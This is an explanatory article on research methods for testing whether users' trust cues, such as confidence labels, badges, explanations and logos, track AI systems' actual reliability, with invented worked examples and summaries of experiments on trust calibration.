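# Testing whether user trust cues track the actual trustworthiness of AI systems

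## What trust cues are, and what it means for trust to track trustworthiness

A trust cue is anything a user can perceive in or around an AI system that influences how much they trust it. Examples include citations under a chatbot's answer, a confidence percentage, a polished layout, an assertive tone, a company logo and a safety label. People rely on cues because they can rarely inspect the system itself. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain cannot see its error rate on cardiac questions and usually cannot check the answer.

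Long before chatbots, psychologists and engineers were studying whether people trust machines to the right degree, mostly with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the vocabulary for later work on AI, opens with examples of too much trust and too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Whether a cue that raises trust is a good one therefore depends on the system behind it.

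### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that a system will do what the user relies on it to do, in a situation where something could go wrong. Lee and See instead treat trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs and shapes intentions and behaviour, while a much-cited 1995 definition by the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Questionnaires tend to blur the difference. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of them ask both whether people trust a system and whether they think it is reliable.

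The condition that something could go wrong matters more. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give the example of a loan officer who uses a credit score from an AI system. A wrong score can lead to a default, and trust is only at issue if the officer sees that outcome as both bad and possible. They argue that an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They applied rough thresholds for effort and stakes to the seven text datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for research on interpretable language models, and only two or three passed.

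Some philosophers argue that people can't trust an AI system, only rely on it as they rely on a chair, because trust requires good will or a sense of commitment from the other side. Everett and colleagues allow that this may be correct but reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust anyway. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Trust cues can be tested as long as people treat AI systems this way, even if the philosophers are right.

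Trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to do what users rely on it to do, whatever anyone believes about it. Perceived trustworthiness is a user's estimate of that capacity. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, place cues between the two, because people can't observe actual trustworthiness directly and have to infer it from cues. They may overlook a useful cue or give weight to a useless one. Developers also have to infer part of a system's trustworthiness, since they can test it on only some of the cases it will meet, but they can count how many of those it gets right. Reliability, the share of a stated kind of task that the system gets right, is the part of trustworthiness that researchers most often test.

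The words "stated kind of task" matter in that definition because the same system can be trustworthy for one person and not for another. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both want a skin-cancer classifier to be right 90 percent of the time. The classifier is right 95 percent of the time on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the first person. People can also have different standards for the same system. A novice might accept a diagnostic system that is right 85 percent of the time because it beats the novice's own judgment, while an expert might require 95 percent. Any test that compares everyone's trust with one overall accuracy figure ignores these differences.

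Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on the system's output. It usually accompanies trust, but the two are only loosely linked. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Conversely, Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgments by similar amounts on advice from either. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) conclude in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study which records only reliance has not really measured trust.

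Papers still use the word "trust" inconsistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "demonstrated trust" to mean how well a system achieves the required performance in specific situations, which is close to what others call reliability. It therefore helps to check what a "trust" score in this literature measured.

### What a cue can reflect

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) divides trustworthiness into three kinds of attribute, adapted from older work on trust between people and trust in automation.

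- Ability is what the system can do. It covers overall accuracy, but also whether the system performs equally well for different demographic groups and whether it holds up when the data change.
- Benevolent intention concerns what the developers built the system for, including whether they meant it to protect users' privacy.
- Sound process concerns how the system arrives at its output: whether its logic is free of flaws, for instance, and whether it optimises for the right goal.

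An AI system can be competent without serving its users' interests. For example, a symptom checker could diagnose accurately and still steer patients towards treatments its owner sells. A cue that reflects only the system's ability would not help patients detect this steering.

A display of capability also does not automatically improve people's opinion of everything else about a system. Mao, Shi and Jia (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, randomly assigned 270 US Reddit users to an embedded assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. People who saw three functions perceived the assistant as more versatile, but no other main effect of the displays remained significant after correction across the six outcomes. With 270 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it does not support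 the idea that a longer feature list increases general trust. Mao and colleagues recommend measuring ability, integrity and benevolence separately.

Experiments have often found that transparency features, such as explanations of an output, raise trust even in models that people should not rely on. The obvious explanation is that users misjudge the models' accuracy, but Liao and Sundar suggest that the features may instead improve users' opinion of the developers' intentions or the system's process without changing their opinion of its ability. This is a conjecture, but if it is right for even some users, a test that compares a single trust score with accuracy will misdescribe what those users got wrong, or whether they got anything wrong.

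### Where cues come from

Cues also differ in who or what produces them. Most common cues fall into one of the rows below, though the boundaries between rows are not perfectly sharp.

| Produced by | Common cues | What they can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The answer itself, its wording and tone, citations in the text, confidence estimates, explanations | Mostly ability and process |
| The interface | Layout, chat format, logo, response time, standing disclaimers, customisation controls | Sometimes ability or intention, often nothing about the model |
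| Outsiders | Audits, certificates, regulators' findings, user reviews, a colleague's recommendation | Any of the three attributes, depending on what the outsider examined |

Liao and Sundar describe a hypothetical symptom checker used by a patient and a primary care doctor. The patient trusts the app in large part because of its sleek design and chatbot format, neither of which indicates how good its diagnoses are. Research on websites suggests that this is common. In a survey of 2,500 people by the psychologist B. J. Fogg, people judging a site's credibility mentioned its "design look" more often than any other feature.

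The same cue can also be more useful to one user than to another. The symptom checker explains each diagnosis by listing the symptoms that counted most. A doctor can notice when that list makes no medical sense. A patient who cannot do this may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and will then trust a bad diagnosis as readily as a good one.

Cues from outsiders could help, since an auditor can examine what a patient cannot, but users have trouble telling where a cue came from. Liao and Sundar class a certificate from the developer's own internal review board among the cues that originate outside the model, and they expect patients to be justified in relying on it. That seems generous, given that the company set up the board. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could use badges for "trustworthy" AI as a form of "machine washing", similar to greenwashing.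 A badge that a designer made without any audit can look identical to one backed by months of auditing.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust is trusting a system more than its trustworthiness justifies, and under-trust is trusting it less than that. Over-trust tends to lead to what Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use automation, called misuse. This is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine properly or let its output bias their decisions. Under-trust tends to lead to what they called disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation.

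False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers who want an alarm to miss nothing make it very sensitive. If the dangerous condition is rare, most of the alarms will then be false even when the detector is good, and operators learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who must work with the machine, which can promote both misuse and disuse.

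Lee and See connect these behaviours to trust, with over-trust leading to misuse and under-trust, which they call distrust, leading to disuse. This link doesn't always hold. For example, a nurse who accepts every suggestion at the end of a double shift may be tired rather than trusting.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes that in medicine, over-trust exposes patients to preventable harm, while under-trust denies them the benefit of a system that works. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* summarises research that may show under-trust. Physicians who did not know who had written a set of answers to medical queries rated those from a language model as better and more empathetic than those from human physicians. Yet studies in various domains find that people have reservations about AI-generated content once they learn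 that an AI system produced it. The cue in these studies is the disclosure of authorship. Whether the reservations amount to under-trust depends on how accurate the advice is, which ratings of quality alone cannot establish.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found some evidence of both errors in the same group of people. They showed 15 chatbot replies about common health problems, ten accurate and five inaccurate, to 115 adults, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. For each accurate reply, between 62 and 87 percent of participants agreed that it was accurate. The share who agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate ranged from 11 percent, for one about heartburn, to 36 percent, for one about a headache with visual disturbance. Thirty percent rejected an accurate reply about a child with a high fever.

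The exact percentages deserve some caution because Denecke and Gabarron decided for themselves which replies were accurate, without a clinician's check. Participants also judged hypothetical cases with nothing at stake, which is a serious limitation under the strict definition of trust above.

### Four views of a good test

Trust tracks trustworthiness when the two rise and fall together. This could mean that people trust a better system more than a worse one, or that they trust a single system's right answers more than its wrong ones. Lee and See use separate terms (calibration, resolution and specificity) for different ways trust can match or miss a system's capabilities. Partly because of this ambiguity, the literature contains four views of what a test of a cue must show.

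- On the causal view, which comes from Jacovi and colleagues, trust must be warranted, meaning that making the system better or worse would change how much people trust it.
- On the information view, for which the model of Schlicker and colleagues gives the reasoning, the cue itself must be associated with the system being right, because otherwise even a careful user can learn nothing from it.
- On the matching view, which goes back to Lee and See, the level of trust that users report must match the system's measured capability.
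- On the decision view, which follows the account of appropriate reliance in Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, users must accept the system's output when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong.

### An invented example

These views can lead to different conclusions about the same cue. The following example uses invented figures to show where they differ.

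A medical question assistant has a strong version, which answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a weak version, which answers 60 correctly. Users see each version through one of three interfaces. The plain interface has no trust cue. The second always shows a "verified" badge, regardless of the version or the answer. The third attaches a confidence label to some answers but not others.

| Out of 100 answers | Strong version | Weak version |
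|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 60 |
| Accepted, no cue | 70 | 70 |
| Accepted, "verified" badge always on | 85 | 85 |
| Accepted, confidence label on some answers | 86 | 64 |

Users also rate their trust from 0 to 100, and the mean rating equals the acceptance rate in every cell, so it is 70 where they accept 70 answers. Real users are seldom this consistent, but the assumption keeps the example small. With no cue or with the badge, users accept right and wrong answers at the same rate.

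With the confidence label they do not. The weak version's answers divide as follows.

| Weak version with the confidence label | Answers | Right | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shown | 55 | 48 | 52 |
| No label shown | 45 | 12 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 64 |

Of the 64 answers that users accept here, 50 are right.

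## Testing by changing the system's reliability

People who trust an accurate system may be responding to its accuracy or to something that would look the same if the system were useless. To find out which, an experimenter who takes the causal view makes the system better or worse and checks whether trust changes. Similarly, a single comparison with a good thermometer could easily miss that another is stuck at 20 degrees if the room happened to be at 20 degrees, but heating the room would expose the fault.

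### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call a user's trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's trustworthiness would change the user's trust. Trust with any other cause is unwarranted, even if the system never fails. Likewise, distrust is warranted only if the system's failings cause it.

Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a user who trusts a model to make correct predictions because its interface looks good. Companies with large budgets tend to have both good designers and good models, so polished interfaces and accurate predictions may well be correlated across the market. But the interface doesn't make the predictions accurate. If the company made the model worse and left the interface alone, this user would go on trusting the model. They also cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence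 in a clinical tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

The best argument for the causal view is that AI systems change. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing what users see on the screen, and a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. Trust based on the model's performance might adjust to such changes, but trust based on the typeface would not, and researchers could not distinguish the two with a survey taken before the change. Jacovi and colleagues raise a similar worry about tests in which users try to predict what a model will do. Users may predict well by relying on something, such as interface quality, that won't be present in other situations.

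### Naming the contract

An experimenter must first decide which of the system's behaviours to change. Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust in a "contract", meaning a particular behaviour the user expects of the system, and that anyone who discusses trust must say which contract they mean. Contracts include making correct predictions, protecting private data and treating racial groups equally. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is confident that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones, so a single trust score for the software would describe neither belief.

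To test whether a fairness certificate produces warranted trust, an experimenter has to widen or narrow the gap in performance between groups. Lowering accuracy for everyone would be easier, but it would test a different contract.

Trust in a model's correctness can concern its average accuracy or its individual answers. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than guessing. An explanation then shows that the model is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. Its average accuracy is the same as before, but a loan officer now has some idea when to believe it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is about whether users can see the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. That seems too strong, since a patient choosing between two symptom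 checkers has a good reason to care which is right more often overall. Still, an experimenter should say in advance which kind of correctness the contract concerns. The rest of this section is mostly about average accuracy.

### From trust in a system to trust in a cue

With the contract fixed, the protocol that Jacovi and colleagues propose has three steps.

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
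2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

The protocol tests trust in a system as a whole, but a designer usually wants to know about one cue. Liao and Sundar build on it to define a warranted cue, which must meet three conditions. The technology's creator must use the cue truthfully, without intending to deceive. The cue must be relevant, meaning it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process. It must also lead its target users to well-calibrated trust in whichever attribute it reflects.

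An attractive layout fails on relevance, even if its designer is honest. An accuracy figure from a fair test is truthful and relevant, but it can still fail on calibration if users misread it. Of the three criteria, only truthfulness depends on the creator's motives, which an experiment on users can't reveal. Liao and Sundar therefore favor cues that take more resources to produce, since these are harder to fake.

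For the calibration condition, they propose what they call a formal analysis, in which the experimenter changes the quality of the attribute that the cue reflects and checks whether trust changes consistently with it. They expect calibration to be a matter of degree. For example, showing an accuracy figure might calibrate trust better than showing the model's predictions alone, but trust might still not follow every real change in ability.

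"Calibration" is a slightly misleading name for what this measures. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches the system's capability. They say it has good resolution when changes in capability produce matching changes in trust. A formal analysis is closer to a test of resolution, so a cue could score well on it while leaving everyone's trust much too high.

### Building the experiment

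The simplest adequate experiment is a crossed design with four groups, in which people use a strong or weak version of the system, with or without the cue. It is usually safest to assign each person randomly to just one group, since people who have seen the strong version may judge the weak one by comparison.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* shows how much work it can take to build the less reliable version of a system. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) built three classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or not offensive. The best, a neural network, was right 97 percent of the time. For the middle one, they took a simpler statistical model and rounded all its learned weights to plus or minus one, which left it 76 percent accurate. They trained the worst on reversed labels, so it was right only 3 percent of the time. Each classifier appeared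 with no explanation, with highlights on the four words that had most influenced its decision, or with highlights on four random words.

Experimenters can instead script the errors. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people an aid for recognising pictures and set it to be right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Scripting gives experimenters exact control over accuracy. It also avoids using a worse model, which often differs from the better one in other visible ways. A smaller language model, for example, may make more mistakes but also write clumsier sentences, so if trust falls, users may be reacting to the prose. But real systems don't make mistakes at random, and scripted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

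Experimenters then need to check that the change took effect, both in the system and for the users. Papenmeier and colleagues checked the system in two ways. Each participant saw only 15 tweets, so they kept a set of 15 only if the classifiers were as accurate on it as on the full test data. They also tested the explanations by deleting every word except the four highlighted ones and running the classifiers again. The label stayed the same at least 97 percent of the time with the faithful highlights and 72 to 77 percent of the time with the random ones, so even the "nonsense" explanations carried some information.

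The check on users is whether they had a chance to notice the difference in reliability. In ten answers, a system that is 90 percent accurate makes about one mistake and a system that is 60 percent accurate makes about four, but a user who can't recognise a mistake will see no difference. If trust doesn't change, asking users to estimate the system's accuracy separately from their trust in it helps show whether they missed the difference or noticed it without adjusting their trust.

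The cue must also come from the system as it would in real use, so that it can change when the system does. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a crossed experiment in which people saw an AI model's verdicts on whether statements were truthful or deceptive. The model was right either 54 or 89 percent of the time, and the researchers randomly assigned each verdict one of five confidence levels. This design works well for studying how people react to displayed confidence, but it can't show whether a real confidence display helps trust track accuracy, because random assignment removes the link between the display and the model. Papenmeier and colleagues kept that link for their faithful highlights, which they generated from each classifier.

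### Why the average effect misleads

A convenient way to summarise a crossed experiment is the tracking slope, which is not a standard statistic but is easy to compute. It is the change in trust divided by the change in reliability, with both on a scale from 0 to 100:

tracking slope = (trust in strong version − trust in weak version) ÷ (reliability of strong version − reliability of weak version)

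A slope of 1 means that trust moves point for point with reliability, while a slope of 0 means that trust stays the same when reliability changes. In the invented example of the medical question assistant, the strong version is right 90 percent of the time and the weak one 60 percent, so the slope is always the change in trust divided by 30 percentage points.

| Interface | Trust in strong version | Trust in weak version | Average effect of cue | Tracking slope |
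|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70 | 70 | n/a | 0/30 = 0 |
| "Verified" badge | 85 | 85 | +15 | 0/30 = 0 |
| Confidence label | 86 | 64 | +5 | 22/30 = 0.73 |

The badge raises trust by 15 points for both versions of the system, while the label raises it by 16 points for the strong version and lowers it by 6 for the weak one. The label's two effects partly cancel out, so its average effect is only 5 points, and a company that tested only whether each cue raises trust would choose the badge. Statisticians call the difference between a cue's two effects the interaction, which for the label is 16 − (−6) = 22. It shows whether the cue makes trust more sensitive to the system's quality, which the average effect does not.

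The no-cue groups matter here too, because users sometimes notice mistakes unaided, so their trust can track reliability somewhat even without a cue. If the slope were 0.5 both with and without the cue, the cue would have contributed nothing. The cue's effect on how well trust tracks reliability is the difference between the slopes, which equals the interaction divided by the change in reliability.

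Estimating an interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many participants, because with four groups of equal size its standard error is twice as large. This may be one reason many experiments vary the cue but not the system. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged a language model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems in one of five formats, with different kinds of explanation. Everyone saw four right answers and four wrong ones. This design can compare the formats at that level of accuracy, but it can't produce a tracking slope because accuracy didn't vary. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), the researchers also kept the system's accuracy constant and varied how users could give it feedback. Experiments like these can still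 identify a bad cue, because if trust changes while the system stays the same, its reliability can't be the cause.

Each cell in the table below gives a mean trust score from Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, measured on a five-point questionnaire. The slopes are calculated after rescaling these scores to 0–100.

| Explanation | 97% accurate | 76% accurate | 3% accurate | Slope, 76% to 97% | Slope, 3% to 76% |
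|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Faithful highlights | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Random highlights | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do, and that explanations don't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. The scores fit this, but the bad classifier was easy to spot because it got nearly all of the 15 tweets wrong and participants had just labelled the same tweets themselves.

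The comparison between the two better classifiers is less encouraging for explanations. Faithful highlights flattened the slope because they lowered trust in the good classifier but not in the mediocre one. Random highlights gave the steepest slope because they lowered trust in both classifiers, but slightly more in the mediocre one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the mediocre classifier disappointed users with both wrong labels and nonsensical explanations. With about 32 people in each group and means rounded to one decimal place, these slopes are too rough to justify using random highlights. The comparison still shows that a steep slope is not enough to recommend a cue.

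Participants' behavior also differed from their reported trust. Those who saw the best classifier with faithful highlights reported trusting it less than those who saw it without highlights. Yet they switched from a correct label to the classifier's incorrect one in 36 percent of possible cases, compared with 6 percent without highlights. These percentages are very noisy because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to make that mistake. Still, an experiment could well find that trust and reliance change at different rates with a system's reliability.

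### Early experiments

Researchers were varying the reliability of machines to study its effect on trust long before anyone proposed a definition of warranted trust in AI. In 1992 Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review, and Neville Moray published an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. As Yang and colleagues describe it, participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

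Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998) restated for the US Air Force in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. Multiplied out, it reads:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Performance runs from 0 to 100. The fault term is a code from 1, for a pump that is off by about 15 percent, to 4, for one that is off by about 35 percent. According to the equation, the largest fault immediately lowers trust by 3.0 points, even if the plant's output doesn't suffer. Trust is only 0.5 points below normal on the next trial if the fault is gone by then, but the loss grows towards 4.1 points if the fault persists. The timing of the third step in the three-step protocol therefore matters, because the same fault can look trivial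 or serious depending on when people rate their trust.

Real faults lowered operators' trust in this experiment, so their trust was at least partly warranted. But operators could watch the plant's output themselves, and Lee and Moray did not vary a cue alongside the faults. The result provides little evidence about what happens when people have to rely on a display because they can't judge the output.

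*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* comes closer to that situation. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. For each of forty dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Halfway through, they saw how accurate they and the model had been.

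The first experiment, with 1,994 participants, varied the model's stated accuracy and whether people could earn a bonus. Some people received no information about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on earlier data. These figures were true because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies, but all four made identical predictions for the forty dates. Before the feedback screen, people followed models with a high stated accuracy more often. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they had disagreed with it. After the screen, which showed everyone a model accuracy of 80 percent, it explained 1.4 percent. The bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

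Whether these people were wrong to prefer the 95 percent model depends on the contract, because the models were equally good for the forty dates in front of them but not for the 500 people in the earlier data.

The second experiment, with 757 participants, repeated this with a model that was right either 55 or 100 percent of the time in the first half. The stated accuracy still affected people who learned that the model had scored 100 percent, but among those who learned that it had scored 55 percent, a stated accuracy of 90 percent no longer had a detectable advantage over one of 60 percent.

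In the third experiment, Yin and colleagues independently varied the model's stated accuracy (50 or 90 percent) and its real accuracy in the first half (55, 80 or 100 percent). All 1,042 participants saw the same predictions in the second half, so any difference in how they treated the model by then had to come from earlier experience. Participants followed the model more if it had done better in the first half, whichever stated accuracy they had seen.

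This is good evidence that a change in real performance can change trust, but participants never learned whether any individual prediction was right. They learned the model's score from the feedback screen, so they received the "observed" accuracy mostly as another number. The experiment mainly supports the claim that people respond to accurate reports of a model's performance, which few real products provide.

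In the first experiment, people in all ten groups agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen, even those who had read that it was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves; only 3.4 percent of participants had done at least as well as the model. An expert who saw the same 80 percent score might trust the model less than before. If so, the tracking slope depends on the user's skill as well as on the system and the cue.

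### What a changed system can fail to reveal

A clear positive slope is hard to explain away, but a slope near zero is ambiguous. It might mean that trust has nothing to do with reliability, that the weak version wasn't much worse, or that users couldn't see that it was. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) compared participants who could correct an image-detection system's mistakes with participants who only watched, while the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. People who made corrections trusted the system less, and the changes in accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. Yet among the people making corrections, those whose system improved agreed more strongly that it was updating correctly than those whose system stayed the same. They seem to have noticed the improvement without trusting the system more.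 The improvement may have been too small to matter to them, or the irritation of correcting the system may have outweighed it, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Trust is defined as warranted if changing the system's capability could "theoretically" change it. Taken literally, this definition covers almost all trust. Even someone who trusts a symptom checker for its polished interface would presumably lose faith if it began getting almost every diagnosis wrong. It is therefore more useful to measure how much trust changes than whether it changes at all, and to do so for a plausible change in reliability, such as a fall from 90 to 80 percent after an update. Testing with a classifier that is right 3 percent of the time reveals little about how users would respond to a change of that size.

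A cue can also have a good slope but produce the wrong level of trust. Suppose the confidence label had produced trust ratings of 56 for the strong version and 34 for the weak one, instead of 86 and 64. The slope would still be 0.73, but users would badly under-trust an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time. Trust can also be too high. In the deception-detection task of *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people generally trusted a machine less when they read that its accuracy was lower. But any stated accuracy, even 50 percent, made them trust it more than when they saw no figure. Explaining the 50 percent figure in terms of frequencies removed almost all of this increase. The researchers varied only the stated accuracy, so this isn't a tracking slope in the strict sense, but it shows how a display can move trust in the right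 direction from a starting point that is too high.

Liao and Sundar themselves concede that a formal analysis is not always feasible and that its results may not carry over to other people and contexts. Yin and colleagues needed 3,793 participants to study one kind of cue with laypeople in one low-stakes task. A company with a dozen cues and several kinds of user would need many such experiments, and might have to repeat them when it replaced the model.

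As a substitute for the formal analysis, Liao and Sundar suggest asking whether the target users have the ability and motivation to examine the cue carefully or, failing that, whether the cue avoids triggering a rule of thumb with little evidence behind it. One such rule is that a system that explains itself must be competent. These questions are worth asking, but the answers are guesses about users, which the formal analysis would test. A cue's relevance is often much easier to check. If a company knows the correct answers to a few thousand test questions, it can count how often its system is right when the cue appears and when it doesn't, without recruiting users.

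## Testing whether the cue itself carries information

On the information view, researchers should compare how often a system is right with and without a cue before they study users. If answers with a confidence label are right no more often than answers without one, any extra trust it creates is a reason to remove the label.

### The lens model

This view goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" from the 1950s describes how people judge things they can't observe directly. For example, people guess whether a stranger is extraverted from cues such as a colourful wardrobe and a lot of talking. Observers can go wrong because the cues are poor or because they use good cues badly. The model separates these faults by measuring how strongly each cue is connected with the trait and how much weight the observer gives it.

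Cue validity is the correlation between the cue and the truth, utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the observer's judgment, and achievement is the correlation between the judgment and the truth.

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model adapts the lens model to AI and also draws on psychologist David Funder's 1995 model of how accurately people judge one another. In their model, a user's assessment can fail at four points, two on the system's side and two on the user's.

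- Relevance: the cue may have little to do with trustworthiness. Any developer can give a system a humanlike manner, for instance, whatever the system can do.
- Availability: a relevant cue may exist but never reach users. The quality of the training data could be a relevant cue, but users may have no access to information about it.
- Detection: users may overlook a cue because they are in a hurry, say, or because the developer put it behind a faint hyperlink.
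- Utilisation: users may notice a relevant cue and give it the wrong weight. Laypeople seem to give more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to the results of large-scale testing.

The model is a proposal with no data of its own, but it helps determine whether the user or the developer is responsible for misplaced trust. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one. A user who weighs every available cue sensibly can still trust a system that is about to fail, if nothing on the screen reflects the problem. Telling this user to calibrate their trust better would do little good, because only the developer can supply the missing cue.

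A university logo may be a cue that fails on relevance. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 116 students and staff at a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot. By default, the university's chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the same model as ChatGPT at the time, behind an interface with the university's logo and colours. People trusted it more than ChatGPT (3.6 against 3.1 out of 5) and reported noticing fewer made-up facts. But when the researchers gave both chatbots 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, the university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the logo goes with fewer errors. The logo may be a better cue to privacy, since the university kept chats out of model training. The survey can't show that the logo caused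 the extra trust, and the difference in trust did not appear between people who used only ChatGPT and people who used only the university's chatbot.

### Locating a fault in the invented example

The weak version of the medical question assistant, which answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, shows how the three correlations work. With the confidence label, its answers divide as follows.

| Pair compared | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Correlation |
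|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and correctness (cue validity) | 48 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 0.62 |
| Label and acceptance (utilisation) | 52 | 3 | 12 | 33 | 0.70 |
| Acceptance and correctness (achievement) | 50 | 14 | 10 | 26 | 0.49 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is:

(both × neither − first only × second only) ÷ √(product of the four totals)

The four totals are the numbers of answers with and without each property. For cue validity, 55 answers have the label and 45 don't, and 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The formula therefore gives (48 × 33 − 7 × 12) ÷ √(55 × 45 × 60 × 40) = 1,500 ÷ 2,437 = 0.62.

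If users decided by the label alone, achievement would equal validity times utilisation, or 0.62 × 0.70 = 0.43. It is 0.49, so users must have some other way of telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps they recognise a few of the mistakes themselves.

Judging by these numbers, the company should fix the label first, because it has somewhat more to gain from a better label than from better-trained users. If the label were perfect and users used it as they use the current one, its contribution would rise from 0.43 to 0.70. If users made perfect use of the current label, its contribution would rise only to 0.62.

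Other combinations would point to other faults. With a validity of 0.05 and a utilisation of 0.70, users would be relying on a label that carries almost no information about trustworthiness, and it would be a mistake to teach them to rely on it more. With a validity of 0.62 and a utilisation of 0.10, the label would be informative but have hardly any influence on users' trust. Users might not receive it, might not notice it or might misread it. The correlation can't distinguish these explanations, so the company would have to check the interface, track users' eyes or ask them.

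The validity of the "verified" badge can't be measured because the badge appears on every answer. With no unbadged answers to compare, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Suppose the company instead put the badge on every answer from the strong version, which is right 90 percent of the time, and on none from the weak one. Across 100 answers from each version, the badge's validity would be 0.35. It would then help a patient choose between the two versions, but not decide which of the strong version's answers to believe. A test of validity therefore has to compare the options the user is choosing between, whether those are answers or whole systems.

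### Models' stated confidence

A language model can attach a percentage to each answer, and that percentage can differ from one answer to the next. Researchers usually test it for calibration, which in this context means that answers with a stated confidence of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

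ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Calibration and cue validity are separate properties. A model that is right 79 percent of the time and states 79 percent confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence, like the always-on badge, can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 95 percent for every right answer and 85 percent for every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a user who learned the pattern could tell them apart perfectly.

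Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88 percent, while their average accuracy was 79 percent. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

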